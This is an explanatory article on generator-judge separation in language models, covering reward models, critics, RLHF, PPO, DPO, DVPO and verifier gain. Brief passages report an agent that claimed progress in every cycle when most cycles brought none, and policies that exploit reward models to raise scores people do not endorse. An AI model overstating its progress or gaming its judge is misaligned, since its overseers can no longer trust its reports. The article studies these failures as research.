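# Separating the generator from the critic in language model systems

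## What does it mean to separate a generator from its judge?

Many language model systems separate the generator, which produces an answer, from the judge, which scores, ranks, accepts or criticises it. The two can be different models or the same model called twice with different instructions. Developers use this separation to train chatbots, review code, pick the best of several answers and decide when an automated agent has finished its task.

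Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The generator writes a function that sorts the list and returns the middle element, which works for lists of odd length. For a list of even length, the median is the average of the two middle elements, but the function returns the upper one. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, it returns 3 instead of 2.5. A program then sends the function to a model in a second call and instructs it to look for errors. If that call reports the even-length case, the program passes the report back to the generator, which writes a corrected version.

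A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Sampling means drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating, so the same request can yield different answers. The prompt is the input text. The context is all the text the model can use at a given moment: the prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, attached files and its own answer so far. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower set of data, and it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. An ordinary call doesn't change the weights, and nothing carries over to the next call unless a program copies text from one context into the other. The reviewer of the median function can therefore have the same weights as the generator without having any of the generator's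 conversation in its context.

Engineers sometimes call this arrangement "generator-critic decoupling", but the label is loose. It did not originate in a single paper, and teams use different names. Saboo (2025), in *Developer's guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK*, which covers Google's toolkit for building agents, lists "generator and critic" as one of eight patterns. In Saboo's example, one agent drafts a database query, a second outputs either PASS or a description of the errors, and the loop repeats until the second agent outputs PASS. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) describes much the same loop under a different name. *Verify by Doing* (2026) has an "Actor" and an "Evaluator", which differ in their instructions, rubrics and procedures while the model weights stay fixed.

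Earlier machine learning methods also separated the generator from its judge. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, one component chooses actions and another estimates how much reward will follow. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces artificial examples, such as images, while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each trains against the other. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cited adversarial networks as the inspiration for a generator and evaluator that built web applications together in 2026. The likeness is partial because neither agent in that system learned from the other. They exchanged files, and a developer rewrote the evaluator's prompt whenever its judgement seemed wrong. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) points to a nearer source, the reward models of reinforcement learning from human feedback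 (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's preferences between answers.

### Forms of judge

| Judge | What it returns | Possible verdict on the median function |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A single number | 0.4, against 1.9 for a version that handles even lists |
| Prompted judge | Whatever its instructions ask for, such as a grade or a choice between two answers | "Answer B is better" |
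| Critic | Written criticism | "With an even number of elements, the last line ignores one of the two middle values" |
| Accept-or-reject verifier | Yes or no | Reject |

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer. In the standard design, this layer converts the model's internal state at the last token of the answer into one number (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The model is trained on pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other, and this training fixes only the difference between their scores. The 0.4 in the table therefore means little without a score for another answer to the same prompt.

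A prompted judge needs no training of its own. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. The prompt tells the model to compare two answers, ignore their order and length, explain its reasoning briefly, and finish with A, B or a tie. *Verdict* (2025) names flexibility as the main advantage of such judges, and lists the brittleness and hallucinations of the underlying models among their faults. Developers can also fine-tune a model specifically for judging.

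The evidence is mixed on whether a judge does better when it writes before it scores. Lambert reports that judges that generate text tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on tests of reward modelling. *Verdict* cites research on algorithmic and mathematical tasks in which selecting answers with generative reward models solved 16 to 40 per cent more problems than selecting them with rival judges. The two findings come from different tests, and written reasoning probably helps more in judging a mathematical solution than in judging a question of taste.

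CriticGPT, the critic in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), takes a question and an answer, then quotes parts of the answer and comments on possible problems. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes such critics from generative reward models, which also write text, but mostly as a by-product of scoring and with little that a generator could act on. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly divides judges that write into critique models and a more general class that grades or compares answers.

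Verifiers often start by estimating a probability. Lambert's "outcome reward model" learns from answers labelled correct or incorrect, and predicts at each token whether the finished answer will be right. A "process reward model" instead scores each step of the reasoning. A cut-off turns such a score into a decision. The verifier can err by rejecting a correct answer or accepting a wrong one, and the share of wrong answers it accepts is its false positive rate. In a loop like Saboo's, rejecting a correct function leads to another round, while accepting a faulty one ends the loop and sends the function to the user marked as passed.

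### Three uses of a verdict

The simplest use of a separate judge is choosing among samples. In best-of-N sampling, the generator produces N answers to one prompt and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. The generator's weights do not change, and the judge only needs to rank the answers. It cannot improve them, so if all eight versions of the median function mishandle lists of even length, the selected version will too.

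A verdict can also prompt a revision. A score alone gives little guidance on what to change, so the generator's next prompt includes the critic's written feedback. In Anthropic's experiments with web page design, the evaluator scored each page and wrote a detailed critique, and the generator went through 5 to 15 rounds. Later versions tended to be better, though the developer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the final one.

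The third use is training. The verdict becomes a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the generator's weights; a generator in this position goes by the name "policy". Lambert gives the core of the calculation as

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to token *a* after the text *s*, the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to move the weights θ to make that token more likely, and Ψ measures how good the result was. A positive Ψ makes the token more likely in future and a negative one less likely. This use raises the stakes of a bad verdict. When a judge errs in choosing or revising, it spoils one answer, whereas a systematic error in training alters the weights and so affects every later answer.

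Some systems combine several judges. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic proposes a criterion for checking the generator's answer, and a separate validator returns 0 or 1 depending on whether the answer meets it. Both the generator and the critic train on the results. A reward model judged CriticGPT's candidate critiques by scoring them, and a search procedure kept the best, adjusting for the number of passages each one highlighted.

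### The two meanings of "critic"

In the systems above, a critic comments on an answer. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, "critic" instead means a value function, which predicts from a partial answer the reward that the finished answer will receive. The reward itself comes from a reward model, a test or some other judge.

The value function helps to assign credit. A judge typically delivers one reward at the end of an answer that may run to thousands of tokens, and the optimiser has to work out which of them deserve it. Take the median function again, with a reward of 1 if the finished code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. From the request alone, the value function might predict 0.5. After the line that sorts the list, it predicts 0.6. The generator then writes the line that returns a single middle element, the answer ends, and the reward is 0. In its simplest form the credit for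 a step, its "advantage", is

advantage = reward at this step + value after − value before

The sorting line gets 0 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the faulty last line gets 0 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. Training therefore discourages the mistake and does not penalize the correct line before it.

Such a prediction, unlike a judge's score for a finished answer, depends on which model will finish the answer, since a stronger generator may recover from a poor start. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, found that even GPT-5, a strong general model, estimated value poorly when it knew too little about the generator. They also point out that a value function serves as a baseline and leaves the training objective unchanged on average, so a poor one makes learning noisier. A poor reward model, by contrast, changes what the policy learns to do.

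Many current training methods leave out the value function, which is the "critic" in actor-critic methods. They sample several answers to the same prompt, compare each answer's reward with the others, and give every token in an answer the same credit. They still need a source of reward. The two meanings of "critic" have recently begun to overlap. Shan and colleagues propose a "generative critic" that writes out its reasoning about a partial solution before giving a score from 0 to 10. It produces text, like a critic in the first sense, but it is also a value function because its score is a forecast.

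### Kinds of separation

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) defines four ways a judge can be separate from a generator: by context, time, role and model. Song also restricts what the reviewer learns about the task.

With no separation, the generator writes the median function and is then asked to check it in the same conversation. The context still holds the request, the code and any reasoning behind it, perhaps including a remark that the middle element is the median. Context independence means that the reviewer does not see that conversation. In Song's notation, the reviewer's findings then depend on the artifact alone, *P*(findings | artifact), rather than on both the artifact and the transcript *G* that produced it, *P*(findings | artifact, *G*). Fresh-context review does this by giving the same model the function in a new session, without its history.

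Independence in time means that the reviewer makes a single pass and has no memory of earlier rounds. Asking the same reviewer to look again in a follow-up message removes this independence. If the first review called the median function correct, the second starts with that opinion in its context.

Role, which Song calls structural independence, concerns whether the generator controls the reviewer. The generator might launch the reviewer, write its instructions and decide which findings to act on. Or a program outside both could send the function for review and withhold it from the user until it passes. A separate role can matter even when both use the same weights. Anthropic found it far easier to make a standalone evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work, although separation alone did not eliminate the evaluator's leniency. This finding comes from one developer's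 experience with a few applications, without a controlled comparison.

Model independence means assigning the median function to a different model, typically from another developer. Song warns that the two models may still share training data or make related errors. Some models are only partly independent. CriticGPT and the versions of ChatGPT used alongside it, for example, started from the same checkpoint, a saved set of weights, and diverged only through later training.

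Restricting information means showing the reviewer the function but not the request. Song's rationale is that a reviewer without the requirements has to judge the work on its own merits instead of checking it against stated goals. But the reviewer may then miss errors. In the median example, if the function is named "middle" and the reviewer doesn't know that the user wanted a median, returning the upper of two middle elements is a defensible choice.

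These properties tend to change together. In Song's experiment, the fresh-context reviewer saw neither the conversation nor the request, and no reviewer from another developer saw the conversation. A difference in results between two arrangements may therefore have more than one cause.

The check can also be something other than a language model. A Python interpreter can run the median function on 1, 2, 3 and 4 and compare the result with 2.5. It shares no training with the generator, and persuasive comments in the code don't affect it. Similarly, a database's parser could check whether the query in Saboo's SQL example is valid. But someone or something still has to supply the expected result, and if the generator also writes the test and expects 3, the faulty function passes.

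For work without a ready-made test, Park and Choi argue that where a judge gets its evidence matters more than how good the judge is. Their proposed evaluator consults databases, version histories and web analytics, while an ordinary judge sees only what the agent has written. In a pilot experiment, their agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56 per cent of them brought no measured gain or made things worse. A strong judge read the full text of the work and every change to it, yet 44 per cent of the cycles it accepted were regressions, and it rejected 38 per cent of the real improvements. On a second task, where the work itself contained the evidence of success, the same judge accepted no false claims of progress. The experiment used one agent, so the percentages may not apply to other systems. The median function resembles the second task, because everything needed to find its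 error is in the code and the request.

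## How does RLHF split generating from judging?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the split between generator and judge to tasks that no program can check. We can test the median function by running it, but we can't find out which of two summaries is better that way. People can judge the summaries, but they are too slow and expensive to score every answer a model produces during training. RLHF therefore uses people's comparisons to train a reward model, which then scores the generator's answers.

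The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard pipeline into supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and policy optimisation. There are four steps if collecting comparisons is counted separately.

### From demonstrations to a trained policy

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and a pretrained model trains to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already gives some of the time, so without this step there may be no good answers to strengthen. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a search agent that wrote malformed queries before fine-tuning. Every attempt failed the same format check, so the reward stayed flat.

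In the second step, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt and labellers compare them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The labellers for that project ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a single ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

The third step fits the reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that treats a preference as a contest between two scores. The probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is

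P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

averaged over all comparisons, where x is the prompt.

A mistaken label on a clear case affects the reward model's training more than a correct one. Of the two versions of the median function from the table of judges, the one that handles even lists has a score of 1.9 and the faulty one has a score of 0.4. The difference is 1.5, so the reward model's predicted probability that a labeller prefers the correct version is σ(1.5) = 0.82. If the labeller did prefer it, the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20, and training pushes the scores slightly further apart. If the labeller overlooked the bug and chose the faulty version, the loss is −log 0.18 = 1.70,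 and training pushes the scores together about four and a half times as hard.

Only the difference between scores matters, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point. They shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

The fourth step trains the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of the answers y that the policy π writes. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, normally the model from the first step. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers, and β sets the price of drift. A single answer earns the penalised reward

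R = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Suppose β is 0.02, as in InstructGPT, and the policy writes two answers of 100 tokens each. The reward model gives the first answer a score of 1.9. On average, the policy makes each token in that answer about 1.22 times as likely as the reference model does, so the log ratio is 0.2 per token and 20 for the whole answer. The penalty is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, which leaves a reward of 1.5. The second answer scores 2.3, but its log ratio is 60, so the penalty is 1.2 and the reward falls to 1.1. Training favours the first answer even though the reward model scores the second one higher.

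*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers close to those in the reward model's training data. The reward model's scores become unreliable far from that data, so a policy can raise its score while people rate its answers lower.

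The founding language model experiments carried out the fourth step with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method. In each round the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the finished answers, and the value function helps to assign credit to individual tokens. PPO also limits how far one round can move the policy. For each token it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

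where A is the token's advantage and ρ is its new probability divided by its old one. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in the median function's sorting line has an advantage of 0.1. Once its probability has risen by 20 per cent, raising it further in that round brings no more benefit. The clip measures change since the latest batch of samples, whereas the KL penalty measures change since the start of reinforcement learning.

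### Four models with one ancestor

A PPO run needs four models. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments all of them descended from the same supervised model.

| Model | Task | Starting weights | During reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Supervised model | Changes |
| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | Supervised model | Frozen |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | Supervised model with a new output layer, then trained on comparisons | Frozen |
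| Value function | Predicts the reward from a partial answer | Reward model | Changes |

The value function has to predict the reward model's scores, so the reward model is a natural starting point for it. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own weights because, if it shared a network with the policy, its updates could damage the policy early in training.

The separation between policy and reward model is therefore partial. They have different weights by the time reinforcement learning begins, and the reward model has learned from human choices that the policy never trained on directly. But both started from the same pretrained model. Suppose that model had learned to treat the median as the middle element. The policy then tends to write the faulty function, and the reward model initially tends to score it highly. Only comparisons in which a labeller noticed the difference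 can correct the reward model's error.

InstructGPT's reward model was less closely related to the policy it judged. Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model with 6 billion parameters, or weights, for policies of every size up to 175 billion. Larger reward models trained less stably and would have made PPO require much more compute. The 6-billion-parameter model started from a version of GPT-3, the policy's own family, that had further training on public question-answering and language datasets. Starting from plain GPT-3 or from the supervised model gave similar results, but all of these starting points were GPT-3 models, so the comparison doesn't show what a judge with different pretraining would have added.

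Training a reward model on comparisons produces a judge that the generator alone does not provide. Stiennon and colleagues tried using the supervised model's own probabilities as a judge, assuming that a likelier summary might be better. On pairs of summaries from the policies trained with human feedback, this measure agreed with labellers at most 50 per cent of the time, while the reward models agreed with them 62 per cent of the time.

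### The founding experiments

Researchers had learned rewards from human comparisons before, but on much simpler problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, training simulated robots and Atari players without access to the true reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better behaviour, typically in three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a reward predictor to these choices using the Bradley-Terry model, while training a separate policy to maximise the predicted reward.

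On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the policy learned a good deal on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. The researchers also tried behaviours that had no reward function, and used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright.

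In these experiments, the labelling continued throughout training. When the researchers used only comparisons from the beginning of training, the reward predictor captured just part of the task. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long, repetitive rallies.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues had already fine-tuned language models on human preferences in 2019, but their labellers and researchers disagreed about quality, and the summaries were mostly copied text. Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their labellers more closely. Their labellers agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent). The team alternated between sending out large batches of comparisons and retraining the models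 on everything collected so far, instead of collecting labels continuously.

The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to those by the posts' authors 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size. Some of the gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length reduced the preference for the policies by about 5 percentage points, but people still chose the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter policy about 65 per cent of the time.

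InstructGPT extended the method from one task to nearly anything that OpenAI's customers asked of GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000 and the reinforcement learning stage 31,000. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, 21 per cent of InstructGPT's answers included made-up information, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-3's.

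Scores on some public language benchmarks fell during reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these drops by mixing in more training on the pretraining text.

The judge in this system reflected the preferences of a small group of labellers following particular instructions. Labellers prioritised helpfulness when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Other people shared their preferences to some degree. Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of the fifth group with 69.6 per cent. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

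### What the split bought

The first benefit of separating generating from judging is that people can judge work they couldn't produce. Hardly anyone could demonstrate a backflip by controlling a robot's joints, and it isn't obvious how to write a reward function for one, but almost anyone can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip. Comparing is also easier than scoring. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave much more consistent comparisons than absolute scores. In their robotics tasks, a reward predictor trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained on exact numerical rewards, though neither had a consistent advantage in the Atari games.

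The second gain is that a reward model trained on one set of labels can score any number of new answers. The 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's last stage had no human labels, and the reward model could score as many answers to them as the policy produced. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. The researchers estimated that labels for one Atari run would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, close to the $25 for computing, so cheaper labelling would have saved little more.

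A separate judge can also help a policy outperform the demonstrations it learned from. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for matching the text of an example, so it penalises an invented fact and a harmless change of wording similarly. A reward model can penalise the invented fact more heavily. This may help explain why people preferred the trained policies' summaries to the human-written ones used in their initial training.

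The experiments do not show that an hour spent comparing summaries improves a model more than an hour spent writing them. Stiennon and colleagues' training set took thousands of hours of labelling, and they could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations as a control. Their supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, and better examples might have closed some of the gap with the models trained on comparisons.

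The value of reusing labels depends on how well the reward model generalises. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model was trained on Reddit posts, yet it agreed with labellers on 66.5 per cent of comparisons between summaries of news articles, while labellers agreed with each other on 66.9 per cent. It detected swapped roles between people in a summary 97 per cent of the time, but it was less reliable on length. When a labeller improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the improved version only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for people.

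### Dropping the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the policy can learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. They started from the RLHF objective in the fourth step, whose best possible policy has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible answer, so the formula is hard to use directly. But it can be turned around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

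r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ(β · log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log probability of the correct median function by 5 relative to the reference model and lowered that of the faulty one by 10. Their implicit rewards are then 0.5 and −1.0. The difference of 1.5 gives a loss of 0.20, as in the earlier example with a separate reward model. Here the scores come from the policy's own probabilities, so the generator and judge are one network. Training needs only the policy, a frozen reference model and a fixed set of comparisons.

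Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function that the Bradley-Terry model can distinguish, so in principle DPO does not restrict the judge. In practice, DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset, while PPO uses the reward model to score new answers throughout training.

The DPO paper's first experiment used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. At any given distance from the reference model, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO had access to the true reward. In that case, PPO's shortfall must have come from the optimisation, because the reward it used had no errors. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 chose DPO's output over the human-written reference 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO. When the two methods were compared directly, human raters chose DPO 58 per cent of the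 time. GPT-4 chose DPO in 54 per cent of cases when its prompt also asked about conciseness, but in only 47 per cent when it did not.

These experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters and included no strong PPO baseline for dialogue. DPO became popular partly because it is much simpler. Lambert classes it and its descendants as "direct alignment algorithms", a branch of preference fine-tuning alongside RLHF. Later comparisons found cases where a separate reward model does better.

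### Freezing the value function

In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep reinforcement learning but replace both the reward model and the changing value function with a single frozen value model. They call the method Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO). "Decoupled" means that the value function and the policy no longer train together.

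The value model trains before reinforcement learning begins, on the same kind of data as a reward model. Its target at the end of an answer is the answer's score, and at each earlier token the target is its own prediction for the next token. A low score for the faulty median function therefore spreads gradually back from the last line to the point where the answer went wrong. How well a partial answer turns out depends on which policy finishes it, so the model also receives a sample of the policy's answers to other questions as a clue to how that policy behaves. During reinforcement learning, the value model's weights stay fixed, and its prediction for each token replaces the advantage in PPO's objective.

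Huang and colleagues argue that training a value model directly on the comparisons loses no information. Once the comparisons are complete, a value function in PPO learns only from the reward model's scores, which come entirely from the comparisons. Direct training therefore uses the same information in one stage instead of two.

That argument is about information, and a frozen value model could still be less accurate. Huang and colleagues prove that both routes lead to nearly the same updates if both give nearly correct values for the current policy. But the policy changes during training, and the frozen model doesn't change with it. They reply that rewards in open-ended tasks hardly depend on which policy produced the answer. This is reasonable for a finished answer but less so for a partial one, as Shan and colleagues' results with GPT-5 suggest. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed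 guidance may fail when conditions change a lot during training, and that DVPO can't make full use of new feedback.

DVPO has shown encouraging results on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It raised the score of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters from 20.6 to 39.2 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot test, compared with 36.3 for PPO and 32.6 for DPO. When training started from a base model and used less data, DVPO and PPO scored almost the same (11.8 and 11.7). DVPO also cut memory use by 30 to 40 per cent and training time by 30 to 45 per cent, partly because it uses three models instead of four and trains only one of the three.

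The frozen model also told good answers from bad ones more accurately than PPO's final value function on a held-out test (68.1 per cent against 60.6 for Llama 3). This comparison somewhat favours the frozen model, because PPO's value function specialises in its own policy's answers and the test used answers from other models. As a judge of finished answers, the frozen model did worse than an ordinary reward model on easy chat questions (88.3 against 95.5) but better on reasoning (79.2 against 65.4).

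DVPO sometimes still uses a reward model. In the experiments with instruction-tuned models, an existing reward model supplied the scores used to train the value model, so a separate model still did the judging, but at an earlier stage.

### RLHF in 2025 and 2026

RLHF is now often one of several stages, and developers of production systems usually run it more than once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how developers keep updating the preference data, reward models and safety policies.

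Programs now do much of the judging. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the reward comes from a check such as a unit test or a known answer to a mathematics problem. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every prompt in that model's reinforcement learning data had an unambiguous check, so its developers avoided training a reward model, which would have added noise. *What Broke & Why* observes that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work. The division between preference tuning and verifiable rewards has also become less clear. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on one of NVIDIA's models, lists chat and safety alongside mathematics and code in its verifiable-reward stage.

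The Nemotron 3 models, Mellum2 and DeepSeek-V4 were trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it, which compares answers to the same prompt instead of using a value function. Nemotron 3 Super generated 16 answers per prompt.

Where preferences still matter, many developers have replaced the single-number reward model with a generative one that reasons in writing before it scores. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) supports this change by citing research in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley-Terry models, which makes them harder for a policy to exploit. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge reads a conversation and two candidate answers, discusses the strengths and weaknesses of each, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. It compares every pair of answers to a prompt, so 16 answers would require 120 comparisons. Such judges need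 a lot of compute; in one experiment in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026), the judge has 30 billion parameters and the policy has 7 billion.

The judge may now also start from another developer's model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model that trained first in 21 environments with verifiable rewards, then on software engineering, and finally in a separate RLHF stage. Its judge started from Alibaba's Qwen3 and was trained on human preference data to follow written principles. The judge also supplied rewards during the first stage. This setup appears to separate policy from judge more cleanly than InstructGPT did, because the two started from different developers' models. But Qwen models, including the one the judge started from, helped produce the data for Nemotron 3 Super's supervised fine-tuning, so the policy may have picked up some of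 the judge's tendencies.

Some developers use an existing reward model as the judge instead of training their own. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a public reward model built on Qwen3 and collects no new human labels. Its RLHF stage takes the prompts from an older human preference dataset but ignores the preferences, so human judgement enters this stage only through the reward model's training. Using the prompts without filtering noticeably weakened the model's other abilities, especially coding.

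DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has done the opposite. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company gave up single-number reward models and that, for tasks without a simple check, the policy itself now scores answers against written rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answering together. DeepSeek says this makes scoring robust and greatly reduces the need for human labels. The company trains specialist models for different fields in this way, then trains the final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them.

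## When is judging easier than generating?

People could judge the simulated backflips in the founding RLHF experiments without being able to produce them. When a language model judges instead, developers similarly assume it can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes this as the working premise of best-of-N sampling and of training on verifiable rewards. How well this assumption holds depends on the task.

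Sudoku is a standard example of a problem where judging is easier than generating. To check a completed 4-by-4 grid, a program confirms that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 4 once. This takes 48 look-ups, compared with 243 for a 9-by-9 grid, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of cells. Solving is harder because an early wrong digit may cause no visible conflict until many cells later. Generalised to grids of any size, solving Sudoku is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

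Factual recall is the usual counterexample. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will tend both to give that answer and to accept it when checking. Checking requires the same knowledge as answering, and the model doesn't gain that knowledge by rereading its answer.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call these the computational and factual forms of the gap between generating and verifying. They add an aesthetic form, as when a reader recognises great prose without being able to write it. Much of what RLHF reward models score belongs to this third group, where there is no correct answer.

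### Verifier gain

For tasks that do have correct answers, three numbers determine what a judge is worth. Let p be the generator's accuracy, t the judge's true positive rate (the share of correct answers it accepts) and f its false positive rate. Of all the answers, a share p·t are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)·f are wrong and accepted. Therefore

accuracy of accepted answers = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

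Verifier gain is this accuracy minus p, which simplifies to

verifier gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The gain is positive whenever the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

Suppose a generator is right 60 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 90 per cent of its correct answers. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 54 of the 60 correct ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct then depends on how many of the 40 wrong ones the judge also accepts.

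| False positive rate | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 93% | 33 points |
| 30% | 12 | 82% | 22 points |
| 50% | 20 | 73% | 13 points |
| 80% | 32 | 63% | 3 points |
| 90% | 36 | 60% | 0 points |

A judge's value therefore depends mostly on how often it accepts the generator's errors. In the 30 per cent row, cutting the false positive rate to 20 per cent would add 5 points, while accepting every correct answer instead of nine in ten would add less than 2.

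*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure to predict how much a system improves when it keeps sampling until the judge accepts an answer. In tests on 144 pairings of generator and judge, the prediction was closer to the actual improvement with ten attempts per question than with three.

The formula pools all questions, so it can mislead when the generator's errors are concentrated in some of them. Suppose the generator always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 40. If the system resamples until the judge accepts, the judge eventually accepts a wrong answer to each of those 40, and accuracy stays at 60 per cent. The system can then gain the 22 points only if it can leave questions unanswered.

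Both rates depend on more than the judge. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The true positive rate depended mainly on the difficulty of the problem. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared their solution with the one they were judging, so on hard problems they sometimes rejected a correct answer because their own was wrong.

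The false positive rate depended mainly on the generator. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32 per cent of the wrong mathematical answers from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but 83 per cent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. These rates are close to the 30 and 80 per cent used in the table. Weak generators often contradict themselves, whereas a strong one may make a single early mistake and reason consistently from it.

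Judging helped weak and mid-level generators most. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

More capable models can also be lenient judges. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 888 proofs that experts had already marked. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 79 per cent of the valid proofs and 27 per cent of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96 per cent of the valid proofs but also 62 per cent of the invalid ones. For a generator that is right 60 per cent of the time, these rates would give a gain of 22 points with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 10 points with Claude Opus 4.8.

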